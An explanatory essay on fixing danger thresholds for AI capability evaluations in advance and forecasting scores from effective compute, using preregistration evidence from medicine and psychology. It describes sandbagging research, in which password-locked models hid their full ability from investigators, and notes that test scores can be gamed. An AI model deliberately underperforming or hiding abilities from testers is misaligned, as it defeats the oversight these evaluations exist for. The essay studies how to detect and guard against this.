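# Deciding in advance what AI capability scores mean, and forecasting those scores

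## Capability tests, danger thresholds and effective compute

Before releasing a new model, many AI developers test it for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as breaking into computer networks or working with dangerous pathogens. Each test yields a score, and someone must decide what it means. Two practices let people make part of that decision before the test. The first is to write down which result would count as dangerous. The second is to publish forecasts of the scores that future models will reach, plotted against time or the computing power used to train them.

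The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a coding model from Meta whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are public. Testers gave the model the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments on viruses. It did roughly as well as human experts. That could be alarming, since it would give anyone access to something like a virologist's advice. But the model did no better than other open models, so its release may have added nothing to what the public already had. Both interpretations fit the score, and a developer that has not chosen between them in advance can pick whichever suits its release plans.

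### What a test can establish

A capability evaluation, or eval, is a test of what an AI model can do, usually a set of tasks that yields a score. A benchmark is a fixed, named set of tasks on which developers score and compare many models. Evals for dangerous abilities rarely include the dangerous act itself, so testers use proxy tasks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that testers can't let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. Proxy tasks include written questions, computer work the model does by itself, and trials in which people attempt something difficult with the model's help.

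In biology, the gap between test scores and practical ability looks large. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5.1% for novices who had only the internet. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with access to language models finished the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without.

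Because so few participants finished, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with language models got further through the intermediate steps, and in a pooled analysis added afterwards, the researchers estimated that its success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best. So the trial is good evidence that a high score on written questions does not by itself mean novices can do the laboratory work, but we can't infer much from it about what today's models would let them do.

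Low scores are easier to interpret. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2024) points out that most tests set the model a strictly easier task than the one people fear. A model that cannot answer questions about biology, for example, is unlikely to give useful advice on building a weapon. When developers use a low score to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the test is called a rule-out evaluation. Such a test stops working once models do well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, an exam about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. All of them scored at least 48.3%, compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts. Scores this high cannot support a claim that a model lacks the dangerous capability, but they do not establish that the model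 is dangerous either.

Even the standard "as good as an expert" depends on which experts the testers asked and how they combined the answers. For its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer questions about faulty laboratory protocols. The median scientist scored 42% and the group's consensus answers scored 54%, so a model that scored 48% would outperform the median scientist but not the consensus.

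A low score is also weak evidence of low ability unless the testers tried hard to get a high one. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, repeated attempts and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Google researchers improved scores on CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark, by up to 20 times using tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. The effort matters because someone could steal a model and retrain it, or discover a better technique after its release. There is no natural place to stop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses the effort of a motivated attacker as its standard but leaves open how much elicitation is enough.

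### Thresholds in words and thresholds in numbers

A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in words, at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. Developers publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, which link each one to particular safeguards. In the 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a release) for its model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some stated uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

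A score threshold is the test result that a developer takes to show that a model has reached, or may have reached, a capability threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), for a model specialised in biology, gives two examples. In one test, the model must pick which of five similar proteins binds to a given target, and OpenAI proposed 50% correct as the level for concern. In another, the model competes with a freely available program to design DNA sequences, and OpenAI set the level at winning 80% of the time. OpenAI based its overall verdict, that the model met the "High" capability threshold but stayed below "Critical", on a wider set of tests.

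Turning a threshold's wording into a number takes most of the judgement. If the threshold is that a model "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause severe harm, someone has to decide how large an increase is meaningful and which weapons count. OpenAI justified its 50% figure by arguing that errors compound over the steps of an experiment, so ability should jump once the success rate per step is fairly high. Five steps in a row do succeed only about 3% of the time if each works half the time, compared with about 59% if each works nine times in ten. But the same arithmetic would support 70% or 90% as well as it supports 50%. Developers therefore have to choose a number, and readers can examine that choice only if the developer states it.

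Developers cannot test constantly, so it makes sense to set the warning score below the dangerous one. The margin between them, called the safety buffer, should be large enough to cover the progress a model may make before the next test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) objects that this relies on milder "precursor" abilities reliably appearing far enough ahead of the dangerous ones. A dangerous ability could follow its precursor sooner than the developer expected, or appear without it.

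### Effective compute

To size a buffer, a developer needs a unit of progress. Months are one possibility. Another is effective compute, which combines the amount of computation in a training run with the quality of the methods. Write C for physical training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform during training. Write A for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much further each operation goes than it did at a chosen reference date, when A equals 1. Effective compute E is then

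E = A × C

Suppose a developer trains a model at the reference date with 10²⁵ operations, so its effective compute, E, is also 10²⁵. For its next model, the developer uses three times the compute and algorithms that are twice as efficient, so E = 2 × (3 × 10²⁵) = 6 × 10²⁵. With the old algorithms, it would have needed six times the original compute to train an equally capable model.

A developer can count C, but researchers have to infer A from the improvement that compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), describes two methods. The first is to pick a level of capability and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it has fallen over time. The second is to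 fit an equation relating capability to compute and date across many models, and attribute the improvement associated with date to better algorithms.

Estimates of yearly gains in compute efficiency vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of a little under three times a year. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Aaron Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated a gain of 16 to 60 times a year. Ho's best guess in 2026 was about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

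The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 2024 analysis covered only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from text, while Scher included the later training that turns it into a finished product. Estimates also vary because companies often do not disclose compute, and a line fitted to a handful of models can have almost any slope. Epoch AI gives the extreme example of GPT-5, which appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, a fivefold gain in one month implies a gain of 5¹² times in a year, or more than 200 million. The statistical method avoids such absurd results but requires stronger assumptions. Ho's 2024 equation treated all laboratories as having equally good algorithms at any given date, and one critic argued that correcting this could make the growth rate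 as much as nine times slower.

A deeper problem is that A may not be a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. The gain grew with the size of the training run, so any value of A depends on the scale and on the older algorithm used as the reference. The models in the study were tiny, and the results had to be extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of recent large models, so the size of the effect there is uncertain. Still, a figure for A from large training runs will overstate the gain in small ones, which matters for anyone who uses E.

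This uncertainty affects any rule that a developer states in terms of effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms, and rounds the product down to 10. At that rate, a sixfold rise takes about nine months. If compute instead grows five times a year, the figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and algorithms improve at the fastest rate in Ho's range, it takes less than four months. Some safety frameworks also use "effective compute" loosely, for anything that makes a model more capable, so outsiders cannot check the rule.

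Effective compute measures what goes into a model. To measure what a model can do, many forecasters use its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would take. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The evaluation group METR estimates time horizons by running models on tasks of many lengths.

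### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

The idea of tying safeguards to capabilities took shape in 2023. Karnofsky, who helped develop it, described the general form of an "if-then commitment" in the 2024 primer: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to implement them. X is a "tripwire capability", another name for a capability threshold. In Karnofsky's example, X is the ability to talk a malicious person through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model has that ability may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them.

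This approach is attractive partly because people need not agree on when such a model will arrive. Those who expect it soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive can expect little expense beyond testing. By September 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would have something similar by a 2025 summit in France.

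The tripwires were stated in words, and Karnofsky acknowledged that they are hard to test. The ideal experiment would give ordinary people a model and some equipment and see whether they could make and release the weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. A laboratory exercise with a harmless substitute is more practical but slow and expensive, so most testers relied on written questions.

In the same month, Zach Stein-Perlman published *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a list of good practices for AI companies. He ran AI Lab Watch, a project that tracked these companies' safety practices, and wrote that nothing on the list was new but no one had collected it before. Besides thorough elicitation, publication of results and access for outside testers, he asked companies to take each capability threshold and "operationalize it as an eval score". A company that could not find the right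 score could set a lower one that would trigger a fresh assessment, and a higher one as a conservative commitment. He also wanted a safety buffer to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in elicitation and the months a company needs to prepare. By his account, Google DeepMind at the time graded its models from 0 to 4 on most tests without predetermined thresholds, and OpenAI had not tied its risk levels to particular tests.

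One of Stein-Perlman's notes shows why the size of the buffer matters. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. One of its papers tentatively suggested an alarm for self-proliferation, roughly the ability of a model to spread and sustain itself, that would go off when a model was likely within a sixfold rise of the dangerous level. Stein-Perlman objected that the alarm should almost certainly go off earlier. If it went off only when a model was within a fourfold rise of the dangerous level, a model just short of the alarm would pass its test. By the next test, after a sixfold rise in effective compute, the model would be at about 1.5 times the dangerous level without having set off the alarm.

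His list also included forecasts. For each eval, or at least for the crucial ones and the cheap ones, a laboratory should also test its smaller and weaker models, work out how the score rises with effective training compute, and extend the curve to models it has not yet trained. It could then compare a new model's expected score with the score threshold before the model exists. A laboratory can do this better than outsiders because it knows how much compute went into each of its models.

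## The case for deciding beforehand, and the objections

### Why developers should fix the interpretation first

A developer may have to delay the release, pay for stronger security or stop training if it concludes that its model is dangerous, but can carry on if it concludes that the model is safe. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) lists this conflict of interest among the difficulties with thresholds, and notes that companies may underestimate risks unintentionally as well as intentionally. The case for deciding beforehand therefore applies even to developers acting in good faith, because people who have spent a year on a model and want to release it will probably find reassuring explanations of a high score more convincing than they should.

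Such explanations are nearly always available. Besides the weaknesses of proxy tasks and expert comparisons, a developer can point out that other public models do just as well, or that some of the questions may have been in the training data. Any of these points can be valid, so reviewers cannot simply dismiss them. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI also warn of pressure to argue that the science of evaluation is too young for an alarming result to justify slowing down. But the developer was ready to rely on a reassuring result before the test, when the science was just as young.

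If the developer has published a rule, readers can see when the developer departs from it. Suppose it wrote that a score of 50% would require stronger safeguards, the model scores 55%, and the developer now says that 50% was too strict. It may be right, but it has to explain what it has learned since, and readers can ask whether it would have raised the same doubts about a score of 45%. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that testers agree on thresholds while designing an evaluation, so that they do not debate them while running it. In its example, a model reaches the threshold if it succeeds 10% of the time at writing code that helps an attacker move through a network and does damage, such as wiping a server.

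A rule exposes a change of mind only if its wording is clear. In notes to *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, Stein-Perlman accused Anthropic of treating one of its thresholds as only an early warning, although he believed its policy required a stronger response. If the threshold was too low, he wrote, the solution was to "raise it officially". He later withdrew the accusation because the policy was ambiguous and had not really committed Anthropic to what he had thought.

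Without a dated document, people argue about what they would have said. The post *Retroactive if-then commitments* imagines a commitment written in 2020 and argues that AI models have since done, or nearly done, everything on its list, so companies should pause development. But anyone who writes such a list today already knows what models can do. A critic can reply that nobody in 2020 would have chosen those milestones as triggers for a pause, or that people have since learned that the milestones are less dangerous than they sounded. A real commitment from 2020 would at least settle what people thought then.

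### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Other sciences have tackled a similar problem with preregistration, in which researchers record what they will measure and how they will interpret each possible result before anyone sees the results. If a trial of a drug that does nothing measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers who can choose their main outcome afterwards can then report that one as a success. Having to name it in advance reduces the chance of a false success to 5%.

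Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements against heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Their criteria for including a trial included direct costs of more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

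The later trials also suggest how registration could have made the difference. In 12 of the 25, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the one they had declared. If they had been free to choose their measure afterward, as many as 14 trials (56%) could have reported a success, almost exactly the rate before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the fall. The later trials did not face much tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Every registered trial also came after every unregistered one, so Kaplan and Irvin could not separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. They say they cannot show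 that registration caused the fall.

Some psychology journals offer Registered Reports, for which they review the plan and decide whether to publish the study before the results exist. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers from the same period. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Deciding beforehand may not explain the whole gap. The format stops researchers from quietly changing their hypothesis, but it also stops journals from rejecting a study because its result is disappointing. Researchers may also prefer the format for hypotheses they already doubt.

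Preregistration without the promise to publish seems to do much less. In 193 preregistered psychology studies, none of them Registered Reports, 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116. If AI testing is similar, a rule that a developer writes and applies alone may change little. The evidence is better for arrangements in which an outsider approves the plan and the result is published whatever it is.

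### Does preregistration improve inference?

Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that a statistical test is only as informative as the match between the statistical model and the theory behind it. If the match is poor, preregistering the test and following the plan faithfully does not help. In their preprint, they imagine someone who predicts the outcome of an experiment at random and happens to be right. Nobody would trust that "theory" to make the next prediction, even if it had been preregistered. They also do not object to explanations devised after an experiment, as long as these then face equally rigorous tests.

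One reply, *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*, goes through the preprint sentence by sentence. The mathematical psychologist who wrote it had co-written nine papers with members of the group and accepted most of their points, including that preregistration cannot make up for a weak theory. But the psychologist saw a narrower purpose for preregistration. It stops people from using the same data to find a hypothesis and then to confirm it, which is easy to do, often without noticing. Even astrophysicists, whose theories are much stronger than psychologists', commonly use blinded analyses to keep their hopes from affecting their results.

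Both arguments apply to AI. OpenAI had only a weak argument for setting its threshold on the protein-binding test at 50%. Recording that threshold earlier would not make it a better measure of danger, but it would prevent the company from quietly raising it to 70% after seeing a score of 60%. Anyone judging a developer's work therefore has to ask separately whether the test measures the danger and whether the developer kept to its rule.

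### Where the analogy with AI testing fails

Researchers who test a drug usually hope to find an effect, and preregistration protects against false successes. AI developers usually hope that a dangerous-capability test will find nothing, so the error to guard against is a missed danger. A developer that can choose which test counts after seeing the results can pick a reassuring one, just as a drug company can pick the outcome that shows an effect. If a model has a dangerous ability and each of five independent tests has a 20% chance of missing it, there is a 67% chance that at least one test misses it.

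*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that studies of how much AI helps people do harm should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science. It recommends recruiting enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. It also recommends that researchers who find no significant difference run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits they set in advance.

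This standard is demanding. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, about 7% of the people without language models finished the core tasks. By the usual formula, a trial would need more than 500 people in each group for a 95% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The trial's pooled estimate would also have failed an equivalence test with a limit of 2, because its interval reached 2.62 times the other group's success rate. A developer could register a trial that is far too small or uses weak elicitation, follow the plan exactly and truthfully report no significant effect. A plan for an AI test therefore has to specify how thoroughly the testers will look for an effect, as well as how they will interpret the results.

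AI tests are also much easier to repeat than drug trials. A large drug trial takes years, while a developer can run an automated test on earlier versions of a model, with many different prompts, before setting a threshold. By then it may have a good idea of the final score and can place the threshold just above it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a preregistered study of how testing conditions affect safety scores, had a mild version of this problem. Its hypotheses were registered after a trial run of 50 cases per condition and were based partly on those results. The paper acknowledges that this made them less genuinely predictive. Developers should likewise disclose which scores their staff had seen when they set a threshold.

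Departing from a plan can also do more harm in AI development than in psychology. Nosek, Beck and colleagues, in *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile*, call preregistration "a plan, not a prison". They advise researchers to deviate when this would improve the research, to report every deviation and, if possible, to show what the original plan would have found. In psychology, a bad decision to deviate mostly produces a bad paper, which others can correct. An AI developer that wrongly overrides its threshold may release a dangerous model, and if it has published the weights, it cannot take them back. This is a good reason to require someone outside the company to approve any override first.

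Many major medical journals began to refuse trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Journals have less power over AI developers, who can publish their own results. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute host a secure registry, with restricted access and an independent review of methods before data collection begins. Such a registry would also suit tests whose details are too dangerous to publish.

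### What forecasts add

A developer that has set a score threshold still needs to know when to expect a model that reaches it. Some safeguards, such as protection against well-equipped thieves, take so long to build that it may be too late to start once the model is finished. One speaker in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* described if-then commitments as a kind of roadmap, setting out which protections a company needs by the time each dangerous capability arrives. The company needs forecasts to estimate when that will be.

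Any developer with a safety buffer already relies on a forecast. A six-month buffer is adequate only if models will take at least six months to get from the warning score to the dangerous one. Publishing the forecast lets other people check that assumption. A company that adopts METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for company policies, both sets deliberately cautious score thresholds and forecasts how much training compute its models would need to exceed them.

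Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, argues for telling outsiders as well. In 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks across the life of a model, including, "as appropriate", before and during training. Belfield suggests that before a large training run, a company could share the run's expected dates, compute and capability level, and whether it expects the model to approach a risk threshold. Outside testers could then have people ready when training ends, and governments could prepare for new kinds of cyberattack or for changes in employment.

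Forecasts also show how well a developer understands its own models. Belfield notes that the expected capability should be consistent with the compute, the data and the length of the training run, and that other people can ask questions if it is not. Once the model exists, they can compare the forecast with the score. A developer that repeatedly predicts 40% and gets 70% should not be trusted with a narrow safety buffer. An accurate forecast is weaker evidence of understanding, since extending a line through past scores might have given the same number.

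A surprising score can also reveal a problem with the test. If a model does much worse than expected, the testers may have elicited its abilities poorly, or the model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), investigators tried to identify sandbagging among models, some of which had a "password lock" that hid their full ability. Under time pressure, they classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five when they could train the models. An unusually large improvement after training was a somewhat useful sign of hidden ability, but it could also produce false alarms.

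A score well below the forecast is a similar clue, and a reasonable response is to train the model on the task and test it again. In the same experiment, training on a single correct demonstration brought out the full ability of all the sandbagging models, although models that sandbag through their own reasoning may be harder to deal with.

Comparing a score with a forecast won't help detect testers' mistakes if they made the same mistakes with earlier models. If testers had run every model on CyberSecEval 2 without the techniques that later raised scores so much, a forecast based on the older models would also have been low, and a low score for the newest one would not have seemed surprising.

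### Objections to fixing thresholds early

An early threshold may be wrong. High scores on written virology questions once seemed a reasonable sign of danger, but novices with language models achieved such scores more easily than they completed laboratory work. A company that had tied expensive safeguards to the written test might have adopted them too soon. Advocates of preregistration reply that people can revise a rule without abandoning it. Nosek and colleagues advise researchers to update their plan before they see the data whenever they can, and a developer could do the same between one model and the next. Revisions are less convincing when they come just after a model has crossed the threshold, especially if they always raise it.

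Where to set a threshold depends on whether missing a dangerous ability seems worse than raising a false alarm. Barnett and Thiergart think that tests are likely to miss dangerous abilities, so they want "red lines" much lower than reliable tests would require. A developer whose model crosses one would halt development, at least until it could make a more principled case for safety. This would cause more false alarms, and developers who expect to lose months to each of them will resist it. A lower threshold that triggers only a closer investigation is less disruptive, but it leaves the final decision until after the result is known.

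A published threshold also shows a developer's staff which score to avoid. They could stop improving the prompts once the model's score gets close, or train the model to do badly on that test. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that sought proposals for better evaluations, listed as an open question how easily someone could lower a model's score in this way without detection. But keeping the threshold secret would help little, because the people with the strongest motive to game it work at the company and already know it. They could also change a secret threshold without anyone noticing.

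Independent testing addresses the problem more directly. A developer can publish the threshold while keeping most of the questions private, and outsiders can run tests that its staff have never seen. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that outside auditors test the model first, the developer then runs its own tests, and the auditors review those and follow up. The auditors would need the same access to the model as the developer, including being able to train it further and use versions without safety training. Gaming would then be harder, though still possible, because it would require deceiving auditors who can look for the hidden ability themselves.

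### Objections to publishing forecasts

Belfield accepts that a company's forecast of dates, compute and capabilities may reveal its costs and next release to competitors, who might change their own schedules to beat it. The proposed remedy is to publish what the company reasonably can and give the rest to trusted bodies such as its home government. This gives officials time to prepare, but the public cannot check the forecast. A company could address this by depositing a dated forecast with a trusted body and publishing it alongside the results. Readers would get no early warning but could still see how accurate the forecast was.

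Barnett and Thiergart raise the more basic objection that evaluations cannot reliably predict what future models will be able to do. They argue that a score gives only a lower bound on even an existing model's ability, and that forecasts, like safety buffers, depend on precursor abilities giving enough warning.

More frequent testing helps if a dangerous ability follows its precursor sooner than expected. But a single cause, such as a breakthrough in training or a better elicitation method, could produce both abilities at once, and then the developer would have no warning period, however often it tested.

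How much it matters to forecast a sudden new ability depends on the danger. If the danger is that people will misuse the model, a developer that tests thoroughly can still discover the ability before release, unless someone steals the weights first. If the danger is that the model will act against its developer's wishes, training it and using it inside the company could already be dangerous, so a test on the finished model may come too late.

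Attempts to predict scores on ordinary benchmarks have had mixed results. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) notes that researchers have thoroughly studied how pre-training performance changes as models grow, but that scores on particular tasks have been much harder to predict. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, however, found that the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly close. That is encouraging for forecasts of known tests a year ahead, but it does not address Barnett and Thiergart's main concern, which is abilities that appear without warning.

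Forecasts can still be useful if they come with honest ranges. A developer might expect its next model to score 40% but see a 5% chance of a score above 65%. If its threshold is 60%, it has a reason to start preparing safeguards now. It can check its past errors to see whether its ranges are too narrow, although it would learn little about the chance of a breakthrough from years of steady progress. It therefore makes sense to prepare safeguards earlier when a forecast is worrying, but still to test the model when a forecast is reassuring. Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that commitments to halt development should cover predictions for future models as well as results for existing ones, and that trusted outsiders should be able to verify both.

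## How to write down in advance which result counts as dangerous

A rule that outsiders can check has to specify everything the developer could otherwise adjust after seeing the score: the threat, the capability it requires, the test tasks, the score threshold, the elicitation method, the statistical analysis, the action that follows, and who may change any of these. It makes sense to settle them in roughly that order, because nobody can judge whether 50% is a sensible threshold without knowing what the tasks represent.

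Official guidance covers only part of this. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) draws on work by nine countries and the European Union. It explains how to choose and run tests, but how to interpret the results is outside its scope. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, does include sample wording for thresholds, with invented figures.

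### The threat and the capability

A threat description should specify who would misuse the model, what resources they have and what currently stops them. One STREAM sample describes a small group of novices with about $15,000 who want to make a dangerous pathogen, and assumes that specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for them. Testers then know to check whether the model gives expert advice on those techniques in a form novices can use. A broad description such as "biological weapons" would cover more threats but wouldn't help testers choose between tests. To cover more threats, a developer can register several narrow ones and list those it has left out.

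A dangerous capability is something a model could do that would make a particular threat much more serious. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites UK government advice that several people with the same information should be able to agree on whether a model has reached a threshold. To meet that standard, the threshold must specify the user, the task, the comparison and the size of the effect. For example, it could say that the model "raises the share of novices who finish this laboratory exercise in eight weeks by at least 15 percentage points, compared with novices who have only the internet".

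The hardest part is choosing how large a result must be to count as dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests starting with the amount of harm that would be acceptable, as other industries do. US aviation rules, for example, allow a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. The developer then works out what level of capability would push the risk past the limit.

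An example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a company will accept a rise of at most 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of an attack, and expects ten groups a year to attempt one with the model's help. That limit allows each group's chance of success to rise by only about 0.01 percentage points, far too little for any practical trial to detect. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates are still unreliable, and recommend using these estimates to inform capability thresholds but not to determine them.

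### What each kind of test can establish

The easiest option is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. METR's template for companies behind the frontier uses a similar comparison, requiring scores "substantially lower" than those of frontier models of early 2024 and human experts. A registered rule should replace "substantially" with a number. If the new model scores lower on every relevant test, the earlier safety judgement probably still applies. If it scores higher, the developer needs other evidence to judge whether it is safe.

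A rule-out test usually targets a skill that the threat requires. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a 2025 report from an association of AI developers, calls such skills "bottlenecks". A model that clearly lacks one cannot guide a novice through the whole task. But this argument fails if the experts chose the wrong bottleneck, or if the attacker can get the missing skill from a second model. A high score means that this bottleneck may be gone, but others could remain.

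Early-warning tests use easier tasks that a model should master before it becomes dangerous. A high score should trigger preparation and closer testing, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous now. A low score means the developer has some time, if models really do master the easier tasks first. Pistillo wants standards bodies to agree on lists of these precursor skills so that companies watch for the same signs.

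Human uplift trials, which compare people with and without access to a model, are the most direct evidence of whether the model is dangerous. A large effect is strong evidence of danger, although the organisers usually supply the laboratory, the materials and the goal, which a real attacker would have to find. A trial that finds no clear effect, like the one by Hong and colleagues, is reassuring only if it was large enough and used a model as good as the one the developer plans to release. Practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed doubted that plans on paper are good evidence of practical ability. Because trials are expensive, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers might run them periodically on representative models rather than for every release.

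A registration should avoid the words "pass" and "fail". A model that "passes" a hacking test may have either solved the tasks or been found harmless, which are opposite results.

### Setting the score threshold

Many developers base the threshold on human performance. In one STREAM sample, the threshold on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting is 60%, the average score of science undergraduates. A lower score counts as strong evidence against expert-level skill, and a higher one leads to further testing. A novice threshold like this is cautious, but soon all good models score above it. An expert threshold stays useful for longer, but developers who use one assume that help from a model somewhat worse than an expert would not be dangerous.

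Where no human comparison is possible, a developer can ask a panel of specialists to agree on a threshold, but their agreement may still rest on guesses about how scores relate to harm. Where there is enough data, it is better to run uplift trials with several models and find the test score at which the models begin to help people. Comparing the score with other companies' models is easier, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that each model can look acceptable next to the previous one while all of them become more dangerous.

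Whichever method the developer uses, it should set its warning score below the danger line, with a larger safety buffer when scores are rising faster.

### Fixing the elicitation, attempts and tools

The same model can end up on either side of a threshold depending on how hard the testers try. In a sample results table in STREAM, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with better supporting software. It scores 63.7% when it also gets more resources and the best of its five attempts at each question is counted. If the threshold were 50%, a developer that had not specified the conditions in advance could choose whether the model crossed it.

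A fixed budget of staff time and computing power is easy for outsiders to check, but may be too small for an unfamiliar model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the effort that relevant attackers would make. This ties the budget to the threat, but testers have to guess about the attackers. Testers could also continue until the score stops improving, as long as they define "stops" beforehand. A reasonable compromise is to spend a minimum budget and then stop when progress slows to a preset rate, such as less than two percentage points from two more weeks of work.

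The registration should also say which version of the model the testers will use. Safety training can hide an ability by making the model refuse, so developers often test a version with fewer restrictions. But removing restrictions can damage performance. McCaslin and colleagues cite two tests on which an OpenAI model with safeguards scored higher than the version without them. Under a cautious rule, testers would run both versions and use the higher score.

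Testers also need separate tasks for practice. As a rule of thumb, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70–80% of a test's questions to improve prompts and settings, and keeping the other 20–30% unseen for the final score. In a test with only 40 tasks, that leaves 8 to 12 for the final score, too few for a precise result, so a developer with a small test should write extra practice tasks.

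### The statistical rule: 12 tasks out of 40

Suppose a developer sets the danger line at 50% on a test of 40 computer-security tasks, and has used other tasks for practice. The model gets one attempt at each task and solves 12, or 30%. The exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on tasks of this kind runs from about 17% to 47%. If the true rate were above 47%, the model would have less than a 2.5% chance of solving 12 or fewer.

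If the rule uses the point estimate, the developer compares 30% with 50% and concludes that the model is below the danger line. This rule would clear any model that solved 19 or fewer tasks. But a model with a true success rate of 50% would solve 19 or fewer about 44% of the time, so the rule would often miss a model that had just reached the danger line.

If the rule uses the upper limit of the interval, the developer compares 47% with 50%. The model is still just below the line, but the limit would be 49% if the model had solved 13 tasks and 52% if it had solved 14. Under this rule, a model with a true rate of 50% would be cleared only about 2% of the time. The two rules also give different results if the developer has set a warning score of 40%, because the point estimate is below it and the upper limit is above it.

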